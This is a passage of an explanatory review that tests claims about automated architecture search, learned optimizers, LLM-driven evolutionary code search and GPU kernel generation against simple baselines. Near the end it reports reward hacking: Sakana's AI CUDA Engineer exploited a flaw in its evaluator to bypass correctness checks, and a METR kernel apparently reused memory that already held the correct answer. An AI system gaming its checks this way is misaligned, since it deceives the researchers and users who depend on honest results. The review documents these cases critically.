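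On the Penn Treebank the random designs had an average perplexity of 60.1. ENAS did slightly better at 59.9, while DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0) did worse. On CIFAR-10 all three beat the random designs, but by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues' own statistical tests suggest that the leads of ENAS and NAO on CIFAR-10 were not just luck, so their claim that none of the three significantly outperforms random sampling is too strong for images.

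The narrow margins could mean that the search space contained nothing much better, or that the methods failed to find it. To test this, Yu and colleagues used NASBench-101, a table compiled by other researchers that lists the measured accuracy of 423,624 small image networks. The best network in the table reaches 95.06%, but the best one found by any of the three methods in ten runs reached 93.33%, so the methods missed better designs.

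The researchers traced much of the failure to weight sharing. They ranked designs by their accuracy with shared weights and again by their accuracy after separate training, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

*C* counts the pairs of designs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the image networks τ was 0.195, so the rankings agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For a small set of recurrent cells it was −0.004. Such scores give a search little useful information.

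When ENAS and NAO could read the true accuracies from the table instead, they improved a great deal. The best design that ENAS found in ten runs moved from rank 96,939 to rank 4,610. If *r* is that rank and *N* is the number of designs in the table, the chance that ten random designs would all do worse is

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)^{10}$$

For ENAS this chance rose from 7% to 90%, and for NAO from 62% to 92%, so the controller could learn from reliable scores. However, the formula favors the search methods because it counts only the ten final designs on each side. A random search that could look up as many accuracies as ENAS did would be harder to beat. Outside such a table, reliable scores also require training every candidate separately, which weight sharing was meant to avoid.

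Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method they trained eight searched designs and eight random ones from the same space with the same recipe, and computed the relative improvement in accuracy:

$$RI = 100\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{search}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

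In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the designs found by search did worse than random ones. Only one method, a variant of DARTS, beat the random designs on all five datasets. The methods did better on CIFAR-10, where their developers had tuned them, than on some of the other datasets. NAO beat the random designs by 0.44% on CIFAR-10 but did worse than them on the other four datasets.

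The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search method did. On CIFAR-10, switching from the plainest recipe to the most elaborate one raised the accuracy of random designs from the DARTS space by more than three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search method was 0.69 points. With the most elaborate recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

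Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The designs' accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56% and averaged 97.03%, so even a perfect search among them would have gained only about half a point over picking one at random. Part of that half point was noise, since retraining 32 designs with only the random seed changed moved accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39.

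### What people had already put into the search space

If random designs from a search space perform nearly as well as the designs a search selects, most of the selected designs' performance must come from the space itself or the training recipe, both of which people designed. Later experiments on evolutionary code search suggest something similar.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the efficient operations in the DARTS space with a deliberately poor list, including plain convolutions as large as 11 × 11. The average accuracy of random designs changed by only 0.18 points. The search mostly chooses between operations, so the more important human contribution was probably the cell structure, which people had fixed in advance.

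These results are weaker evidence about searches in other spaces. No method can gain much in a space where even the worst design reaches 96%, and a wider space could reveal larger differences between good and bad methods. A wider space might also contain far more bad designs, and random search would then do poorly, as it did among the programs in AutoML-Zero.

Another way to test an architecture is to check whether it still helps in someone else's code and on other tasks. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) did this for dozens of changes to the Transformer, most of them designed by humans. It kept the training settings the same and held either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant. Most changes did not help much. Those that did were usually minor, used more weights or computation, or had been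 developed in the codebase used for the re-test.

One of the architectures was the Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search. The paper that introduced it, *The Evolved Transformer*, had reported consistent improvements on four language tasks, including English–German translation, the task on which the search was run.

| Measure | Original Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
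| Computation, in trillions of operations | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 |
| Final loss in pre-training (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| SuperGLUE, language understanding | 71.66 | 73.67 |
| XSum, summarization | 17.78 | 10.76 |
| English–German translation, in BLEU | 26.62 | 26.58 |

The searched design matched the original on translation with 11% less computation, but it ran 12% slower. It did better on language understanding and much worse on summarization.

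Swish, a simple function that an earlier automated search had found, gave a slightly higher loss than the baseline when used on its own (1.847). In SwiGLU, where it controls a gate that people had designed, the loss fell to 1.789, one of the best results in the study. GeGLU, which puts a human-designed function in the same gate, reached 1.792, so nearly all of the improvement came from the gate.

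Fixed settings may have put some of the designs at a disadvantage. To find out how much, Fedus and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. The tuning lowered its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They also argue that a useful architecture should work without special settings. That is a reasonable demand of an architecture meant for others to adopt, but it makes the test stricter than one that measures each design at its best settings.

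### Replies from architecture-search researchers

NASBench-101, a table of precomputed training results, was one of the field's responses to the difficulty of comparing search methods. Building such a table takes a lot of compute, but afterwards anyone can run a search method hundreds of times on a laptop and compare it with random search on identical terms. However, the table covers only small networks from one search space.

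Other researchers looked for problems where architecture search helps. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared weight sharing with random search on a series of larger and harder search spaces, using ImageNet and COCO, a dataset for finding objects in photographs. Performance depended on the problem, but weight sharing substantially outperformed random search on some large, realistic tasks. This study is less independent than the re-tests, because most of the team worked at Google and it included developers of DARTS and NASNet. Its result is still consistent with the re-tests, since a larger search space leaves more room for improvement.

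*NAS-FAS* (2020) covers a more specialized task, detecting photographs or masks held up to fool a face-recognition system. A method derived from DARTS beat random sampling in all four search spaces, though the choice of space also had a large effect. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, says that random search can find any good design with enough compute but is less efficient than the alternatives.

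Another reply is that accuracy alone was the wrong measure. A phone needs a network that fits its memory and responds quickly, and the best compromise differs from one device to the next. *FairNAS* (2019) describes a search that trains one large shared network, then uses it to look for designs within limits on response time, number of operations and memory. The team can reuse the trained network for each new device. Working out each compromise by hand would be tedious, so the search could be useful even if it never beat the best human design on accuracy.

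David So and colleagues, who developed the Evolved Transformer, later ran a lower-level search in which a program rearranged the basic operations that make up a Transformer. The resulting model, Primer, took less compute to train as a language model than the original Transformer and other variants. They attribute most of the improvement to two simple changes, squaring the output of a common function called ReLU and adding a small convolution. Anyone can copy these changes into another model without the rest of the design. Small changes of this kind were also the ones that tended to transfer in Fedus and colleagues' tests.

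### VeLO and the AlgoPerf competition

Optimizers are easier to compare than architectures in one respect, because the network can stay the same. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, by Rezk and colleagues, tested VeLO on a public set of workloads from the industry consortium MLCommons, which are larger than the small tasks its developers had mainly used. VeLO did not lower the training loss faster than competing optimizers, and the networks it trained were not reliably better. Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because its results depend heavily on the run length that the user sets.

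MLCommons used the same family of workloads for AlgoPerf, a competition between training methods. The score is the time an entry takes to reach a set level of performance on fixed hardware, so taking fewer steps helps an optimizer only if it reduces the total time. The eight main workloads cover image recognition, speech recognition, translation, medical imaging, click prediction and the properties of molecules. Entrants in one division submit a single list of settings to try on every workload, while methods in the other division have to tune themselves.

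In the first competition, whose results came out in 2024, optimizers designed by people won both divisions. A version of Shampoo won the division with tuning and was about 28% faster than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of Adam. A version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule won the self-tuning division.

Shampoo differs from Adam in treating the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. If *G* is the matrix of gradients, Shampoo adds up *GG*ᵀ over the steps to get *L*, adds up *G*ᵀ*G* to get *R*, and then changes the weights *W* by

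$$\Delta W = -\eta\, L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}$$

Muon, another human design, is closely related. Any matrix can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* describe directions and Σ contains the matrix's strength along each of them. Muon factors the momentum matrix this way, sets every strength to 1, and uses *UV*ᵀ as the update. If the momentum is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, Muon still moves equally far in both. On the first step, Shampoo's formula also reduces to *UV*ᵀ. Lion also equalizes the size of the update, but for each weight separately, by keeping only the update's sign.

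### Speed-ups over a well-tuned AdamW

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these re-tests for language models. It compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The training text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. At eight times that amount, a model of 1.2 billion weights is trained on roughly 190 billion tokens.

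Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Developers had claimed the same speed-up for many new optimizers, including Sophia and MARS. A poorly tuned AdamW baseline could produce that result even if the new optimizer were no better.

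To avoid this, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, keeping any change that helped, until no change did. They repeated this for six combinations of model size and data, and used the trends to predict good settings for the largest model. Even similar methods needed different settings. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so giving both the same value would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

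With this treatment, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were all matrix-based, like Muon, and their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.3–1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Muon was best with little data but fell behind two other matrix-based optimizers at eight times the Chinchilla amount. One of them, Soap, descends from Shampoo, which was not among the eleven.

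These speed-ups are measured in tokens needed to reach a given loss rather than in time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good implementation kept the extra time per step for matrix-based methods below 10%. A speed-up of 1.1 with an overhead near 10% would save almost no time.

Lion was the only one of the eleven optimizers that came from an automated search, and none was a learned optimizer. Wen and colleagues grouped Lion with the methods that adjust each weight separately, all of which performed close to AdamW once tuned. Lion's developers reported a similar result on large language models. Lion still uses less memory than AdamW, but people designed the optimizers that beat AdamW most clearly in these tests.

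Careful re-tests can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Semenov and colleagues, appeared at about the same time, covered models of up to 720 million weights, and ranked MARS above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Gradients are noisy at that size, so a method that reduces noise has an advantage. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. The two teams also chose different learning rates for the larger models. If Wen and colleagues are right, the choice of hardware can affect which optimizer performs best, because it influences the batch size.

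Work from 2026 mostly accepts the point about baselines. The review *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune before claiming to beat AdamW, including the learning rate, its schedule, weight decay and batch size. *OmniOpt* (2026) also treats AdamW as a strong baseline, and identifies a combination of MARS and AdamW as the most stable improvement of its kind, though it needs more memory and computation.

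*ARO* (2026) describes two more ways to exaggerate a speed-up. One is to store the weights themselves at low precision, which its developers say produced unrealistically large gains over AdamW. The other is to give the new optimizer a shorter run and compare when each method reaches a target loss. The loss usually drops quickly when the learning rate falls near the end of a run, so the new optimizer reaches that drop sooner, and part of its measured speed-up comes from the learning-rate schedule.

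*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds an advantage of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion weights. It also presents Hyperball, a modification that controls the size of the weight matrices directly instead of through weight decay. With Hyperball, Muon was 20–30% ahead of AdamW, and the lead grew with longer training, so the decline that Wen and colleagues measured may not apply to every new optimizer. On a model with 8 billion weights, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. However, the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand, so it is unclear how much of that difference would remain if AdamW were better tuned.

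## Controlled experiments on evolutionary code search

When evolutionary code search finds a good program, the result could be due to the language model that writes the programs, the loop that selects programs and feeds them back to the model, the evaluator and the search space it defines, or the hints and starting program that people supplied. A new record doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the rest the same, as in the re-tests of architecture search that replaced the search method with random search.

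### Replacing the loop with simple sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) replaces the loop with two much simpler procedures. Independent sampling sends the same prompt to a language model many times, runs all the programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling starts with 20 programs made this way. For each program in each later batch, the prompt also includes three earlier programs and their scores, drawn at random from those that ran without errors. After ten batches, it starts again from scratch. Scores do not affect the draw, so neither procedure selects for high scores along the way.

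The comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve from the company Sakana AI. It was hardly hostile to ShinkaEvolve, since Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni did part of the research there as an intern, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for language-model calls, on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

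| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve, as published | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's overlapping sets | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
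| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Evenly spread points in the plane | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling therefore performed about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling did somewhat worse.

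Independent sampling has the advantage that one large sample shows what smaller budgets would have achieved. If *c* of *n* sampled programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a budget of *k* programs includes at least one of them is

$$P = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 such programs among 2,000, a budget of 500 would succeed about 94% of the time. By this kind of estimate, both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. However, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because all three methods together cost more than $70 per problem. Luck in that run therefore affects every estimate.

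The comparison changed the models as well as the loop. Both baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve split its calls between that model and cheaper ones. Some of the results are also weak evidence about which method is better. On the touching-spheres problem, all three fell far short of 592, the record before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, and a loop could matter more under those conditions. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger budgets, and point to later work in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

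Sequential sampling also did well in two other areas. It beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions, with 24 hours for each. Independent sampling beat AIDE on only two, which suggests that seeing earlier programs helps in these competitions. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests, where each method could generate 50 programs.

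### Hints, search spaces and lucky scores

The researchers gave every method the same short prompts because hints alone can change the outcome. The circle problem is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for it includes the best known result, advice on where to put large and small circles, and the name of a suitable software library. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that only described the task.

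The same hints made both baselines slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their system tended to make. In an earlier version of the work, independent sampling matched the record when given a different hint, a function that computes the largest radii exactly.

Changing the search space had a larger effect. In the uncertainty inequality, candidate functions are sums of standard terms with adjustable weights, and earlier mathematicians had stopped at four terms. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled the terms to reduce numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then lowered the bound to 0.3482. This improvement was roughly twenty times as large as the one from AlphaEvolve's search, which had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Shrinking a search space worsened the results. When no circle could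 have a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at the same total, 2.514.

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space matters far more than the search method. This is convincing for small spaces, which any reasonable method can exhaust. It is less certain for problems such as the two autocorrelation inequalities, where a candidate can have any number of parts and the methods reached different results.

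A noisy evaluator creates another problem, because the search may select a program that was merely lucky. The researchers tested this with scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. The evaluator ran each scaffold three times on 30 questions from a mathematics competition. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the accuracy to 0.5 percentage points would take about 60 runs per question. With three runs it would be about

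$$0.5\times\sqrt{60/3}\approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

If a search compared 50 equally good scaffolds, the best score would be about 5 points too high through luck alone. In the experiment, the scaffolds chosen by every automated method lost more than 10 points on the next year's questions. Simple majority voting over repeated answers lost only about 5 points and ended up scoring higher. Retesting the most promising scaffolds before choosing one largely solved the problem. With that change, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

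### What 121 searches changed in their programs

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the searches themselves, using recordings of 121 runs of four frameworks (ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) on six mathematical problems and ten programming contests. The runs used five language models and had 100 iterations each.

A median of only six edits separated the starting program from the winner in the mathematical problems, and only four in the contests. Most of the other iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. In the contests, the searches began with large programs and mostly refined them, so much of the final program came from the starting one.

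A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types, the most common of which was adjusting numerical constants. About a tenth of the edits replaced a core part of the algorithm, but their odds of improving the score were 1.55 times as high. One of the researchers labeled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched completely on 74.5% of them.

Searches also restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines repeated lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. In one run, the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the original value a few iterations later, and then deleted and restored it again. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines as identical, but according to their appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in their numbers,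 as well as changes to comments or spacing. Some of the 30% is therefore further tuning of constants. Restoring a line can also be correct if deleting it was a mistake. The share of repeats rose during 118 of the 121 runs, partly because the stock of deleted lines keeps growing.

To find out how much of a search's progress comes from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program *p* as a structure *s* with a set of adjustable numbers θ:

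$$p = s(\theta), \qquad f^{*}_{\mathrm{BO}}(s_0) = \max_{\theta} f\big(s_0(\theta)\big), \qquad \Delta(s_0) = f^{*}_{\mathrm{evo}} - f^{*}_{\mathrm{BO}}(s_0)$$

Here *f* is the evaluator's score, and *s*₀ is the structure of a program from partway through a run. The middle expression is the best score this structure can reach if only its numbers change. The tuning gap Δ is the run's final best score minus that score. A large positive gap means the search found a structure that tuning alone could not match. A gap of zero or less means tuning the earlier program would have done at least as well as the rest of the run.

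The researchers had a language model choose up to eight constants in the program and a range for each. They then tuned these constants using Bayesian optimization with 24 calls to the evaluator, the first eight at random points. This improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared the tuned score with the run's final best for 15 programs, and the tuned score was at least as high for 13 of them. In the most extreme case, a run on a triangle problem had finished at 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. Since 24 calls may not find the best settings, the run's final score was at least 0.365 below what that intermediate program could reach.

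These results suggest that ordinary tuning could replace much of the later part of a short mathematical search. They do not show that the whole search was unnecessary, because evolution had already contributed to the structure of the intermediate programs. Runs of 100 iterations may differ from AlphaEvolve's searches, which can use thousands of samples and much longer evaluations. A longer search has more chances to find a new structure after the easy tuning is done, though it could also keep tuning.

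The contests had a second, hidden set of tests, which showed whether improvements carried over. Pelleriti and colleagues scored 30 combinations of framework and contest on both sets. In nine, the public score rose while the hidden score fell. Some declines were trivial, but three were between 489 and 1,995 rating points. In one contest, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

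### Language-model agents against classical tuning

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a loop of this kind that tries to improve a language model's training script. An agent receives the best script so far and the results of earlier experiments, then writes a new version. The program trains a model with about 50 million weights for five minutes on one GPU and measures the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. If the number falls, the new script becomes the starting point for the next attempt. The agent can change the architecture, optimizer, hyperparameters and model size, but not the preparation code, which is in a separate file. Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 bits per byte in fewer than 100 experiments.

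To find out whether this requires a language model, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on the same task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They ran each method three times, with 24 hours of GPU training time per run. The classical methods could change 14 settings within ranges chosen by people. A program had extracted these settings from Karpathy's script. TPE, one of the classical methods, models where good and bad settings lie and tries new settings that resemble the good ones much more than the bad ones. CMA-ES, another classical method, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it toward those that did well.

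| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte, average best (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur: CMA-ES with help from Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | the whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
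| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-0.8B | the whole script | 0.9910 ± 0.0001 |

Ferreira and colleagues' table suggests that a decades-old style of tuning did as well as a strong coding agent on this task. Opus 4.6's average was 0.0002 behind TPE's, about a tenth of the variation between runs, and slightly ahead of CMA-ES's. The paper concludes that even the best language models tested do not close the gap to classical methods, but the table doesn't support that for Opus 4.6. The classical methods also needed far less computation, since the 24 hours did not include the time that language models spent writing.

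The choice of language model made a large difference in the code-editing loop. The smallest Qwen model barely improved on the starting script's score of about 0.991, while Opus 4.6 improved on it by roughly 0.014. The tested agents had no access to papers or other tools, and agents from newer models could do better still. A larger model did not help on every task. When agents could change only the 14 settings, the 27-billion-weight Qwen model did not do meaningfully better than the smallest one, and both did worse than random search.

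Random search was a weak competitor here, unlike in many architecture searches. More than half of its trials ran out of memory and crashed, compared with 11% of TPE's.

Centaur, the researchers' hybrid, runs CMA-ES but lets a language model replace its suggestion in 30% of trials. In one case, the language model changed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit GPU hardware. CMA-ES lacks this background knowledge. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials, the result worsened to 0.9902. The hybrid may not need a strong language model. The smallest Qwen model reached 0.9744 when it controlled 10% of the trials, close to the best result with Opus 4.6, though that figure comes from only two runs.

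### Evidence that the loop helps

Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, removed parts of the system and tested it on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem. Results got worse without evolution, without background information in the prompt, and when only a small language model was available. The version without evolution gave the language model the same starting program every time, so it resembled independent sampling. Its worse results therefore don't contradict Gideoni and colleagues' finding about sequential sampling, which feeds programs back to the model.

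*CodeEvolve* tests the effect of feedback separately from the effects of the loop's more elaborate parts. One version of the system repeated the initial prompt, another used a basic form of evolution, and the full version added features such as an archive of varied programs. The full version found the best solution on all nine problem instances, although another version had a higher average on two of them. On the 26-circle problem, basic evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full version. On the 32-circle problem, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's published result, by less than 0.1%.

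CodeEvolve's developers also compared it with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, using the same language model (Qwen3-Coder-30B), the same evaluation budget and three runs each. CodeEvolve had the best average on six of the nine instances. This test is better controlled than a comparison of published records, but developers usually know how to get good results from their own system. ShinkaEvolve's best total for 26 circles was 2.61551 in these tests, well short of the 2.63598 it reached with other language models. Rankings of these systems may therefore depend on the language model they share.

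ShinkaEvolve's own claim is about efficiency. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, reported reaching 2.63598 with only 150 programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. The system rejects near-copies before running them and sends more requests to language models whose programs have brought improvements. One of its rules for choosing a parent ranks the programs by score and gives the program at rank *r*ᵢ the probability

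$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}$$

With α = 0, every program is equally likely to be chosen, as in sequential sampling. With α = 1 and 100 programs, the best one has a 19% chance and the worst about 0.2%. A higher α concentrates the search further on the current best program. The figure of 150 programs doesn't isolate the effect of these rules, because the run also used the hint-filled prompt that Gideoni and colleagues later tested.

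Some systems also train the language model during the search. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to update the model's weights according to how well its programs score. With a model of only 8 billion weights, it set new records for circle packing and the first autocorrelation inequality, though the latter improved only from 1.50316 to 1.50313. Training beat searching with fixed weights across two models and four problems, which is stronger evidence than the records that the system learns something useful. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not trained on.

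*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve. Gideoni and colleagues list both this paper and ThetaEvolve's among those that compare systems with different prompts, so the two systems' leads over rivals may partly reflect better hints in their prompts. This concern applies less to ThetaEvolve's comparison of the same models with and without training.

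## Timing experiments on GPU kernels and training code

GPU kernels suit code search. A kernel often runs in a few milliseconds, so a program can time a great many candidates in a day. It can also check that each one is correct, without training a model, by comparing its output with that of existing code on the same inputs.

The same kernel's running time changes with the chip's clock speed and power limit. Comparing outputs covers only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a test of a short sorting routine can cover every possible order. The comparison also needs a tolerance for rounding, since a faster kernel may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total. People choose this tolerance, and a loose one lets through kernels that are slightly wrong.

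### What makes a kernel faster

A GPU does arithmetic on numbers held in small, fast memories next to its processing units. The full tables of numbers sit in a larger, slower main memory. PyTorch, a software library widely used to write neural networks, normally runs a separate kernel for each operation. Each kernel reads its inputs from main memory and writes its result back.

Suppose a network adds two tables, *x* and *z*, of *n* numbers each, and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A fused kernel does both operations in one pass, so it doesn't have to write the sum to main memory first.

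| Step | Two separate kernels | One fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Read *x* and *z* | 2*n* | 2*n* |
| Write the sum | *n* | 0 |
| Read the sum again | *n* | 0 |
| Write the result | *n* | *n* |
| Total | 5*n* | 3*n* |

With 100 million numbers of four bytes each, the separate kernels move 2 gigabytes and the fused kernel moves 1.2 gigabytes. If main memory can move 4 terabytes a second, fusing reduces the time from 0.5 to 0.3 milliseconds, although the arithmetic is the same. Storing each number in two bytes would halve the fused kernel's time.

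Fusion speeds up a large matrix multiplication much less, because arithmetic takes most of the time. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, or 2.7 milliseconds on a chip that does 50 trillion a second. Fusing a ReLU onto the end saves one write and one read of the result, about 0.03 milliseconds or 1% of the time. Lower precision helps far more. If the chip has special units that multiply lower-precision numbers eight times as fast, the multiplication takes 0.34 milliseconds.

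### KernelBench and METR's study

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set language models 250 tasks of this kind. Each task supplies working PyTorch code and asks for a faster version that gives the same output. A hundred tasks involve a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Another hundred involve short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and the last fifty are complete networks. The evaluator compares outputs on five random inputs and then times both versions. The score combines the two results:

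$$\mathrm{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\text{correct}_i \ \wedge\ \text{speedup}_i > p\big)$$

fastₚ is the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly and its code is faster than PyTorch on 15 of those 60, its fast₀ is 60% and its fast₁ is 15%.

With one attempt per task, no model beat PyTorch on more than 12% of the single operations or of the complete networks. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the sequences, beating PyTorch on 36% of them. When models could see error messages and timings and try again, the best rates rose to 43% for single operations, 72% for sequences and 18% for complete networks.

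METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, thought that the original test had shown only a small part of what the models could do. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes a more persistent agent that ran eight attempts at a task in parallel. Whenever one finished, the agent picked an earlier version, taking speed into account, and started a new attempt from it, up to 300 attempts in all for most models. METR also removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.

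In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speed-up of 1.81 times. Taking the best result from any model on each task raised the average to 2.01, compared with 1.05 for the best of the original KernelBench results. METR's average can't fall below 1, because it counts the original code wherever no attempt was faster. This is reasonable, since a user would also keep the original code in that case, but it makes the figure higher than an average over all the generated kernels.

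Optimizing a task with o3-mini paid for itself, on average, if the code would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on one H100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU. A speed-up of 1.81 cuts 27 hours to about 15, so the optimization costs about as much as 12 hours of GPU time. According to METR, human kernel engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, and a project that uses a few hundred dollars of computing could never save that much.

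METR guessed that large AI companies spend around five engineer-years optimizing each model architecture for use, about 100,000 times what its agents spent. The agents started from plain PyTorch code, which is much easier to improve than expert code. They failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert kernel for the attention operation, to new constraints.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

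Within a week of METR's study, Sakana AI announced far larger gains. Its system, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), used language models and evolutionary search to turn PyTorch code into kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. Sakana claimed "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's own kernels, including compiled ones (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025), compared with a maximum of 30 times on any task in METR's study.

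A reader on Twitter then examined some of the kernels and found that part of the gain came from exploiting the evaluator. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation program that let its code avoid the correctness check in some cases. A kernel that avoids the check can be extremely fast because it doesn't have to compute the right answer.

An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), added four days after the paper's date, reported that outside analysts had failed to verify the claimed speed-ups and that Sakana had acknowledged the problem. According to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*, the company apologized, said it had closed many loopholes in its evaluator, and promised a revised paper. The same six researchers later published robust-kbench, a benchmark with stricter tests. The claimed 10-100× speed-up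 is not usable evidence of what the system achieved, though some of the original kernels may well have been good.

Selecting for high scores is enough to produce such exploits, but language models may also have acquired the tendency in training. The US standards agency NIST notes that models trained by reinforcement learning can learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward if developers don't design the tasks carefully.

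METR had seen a milder case in its own study, where one kernel was far too fast, probably because it had received a block of memory that still contained the correct answer. METR found it by reading the code and removed it.

### Stricter checks and a fairer baseline

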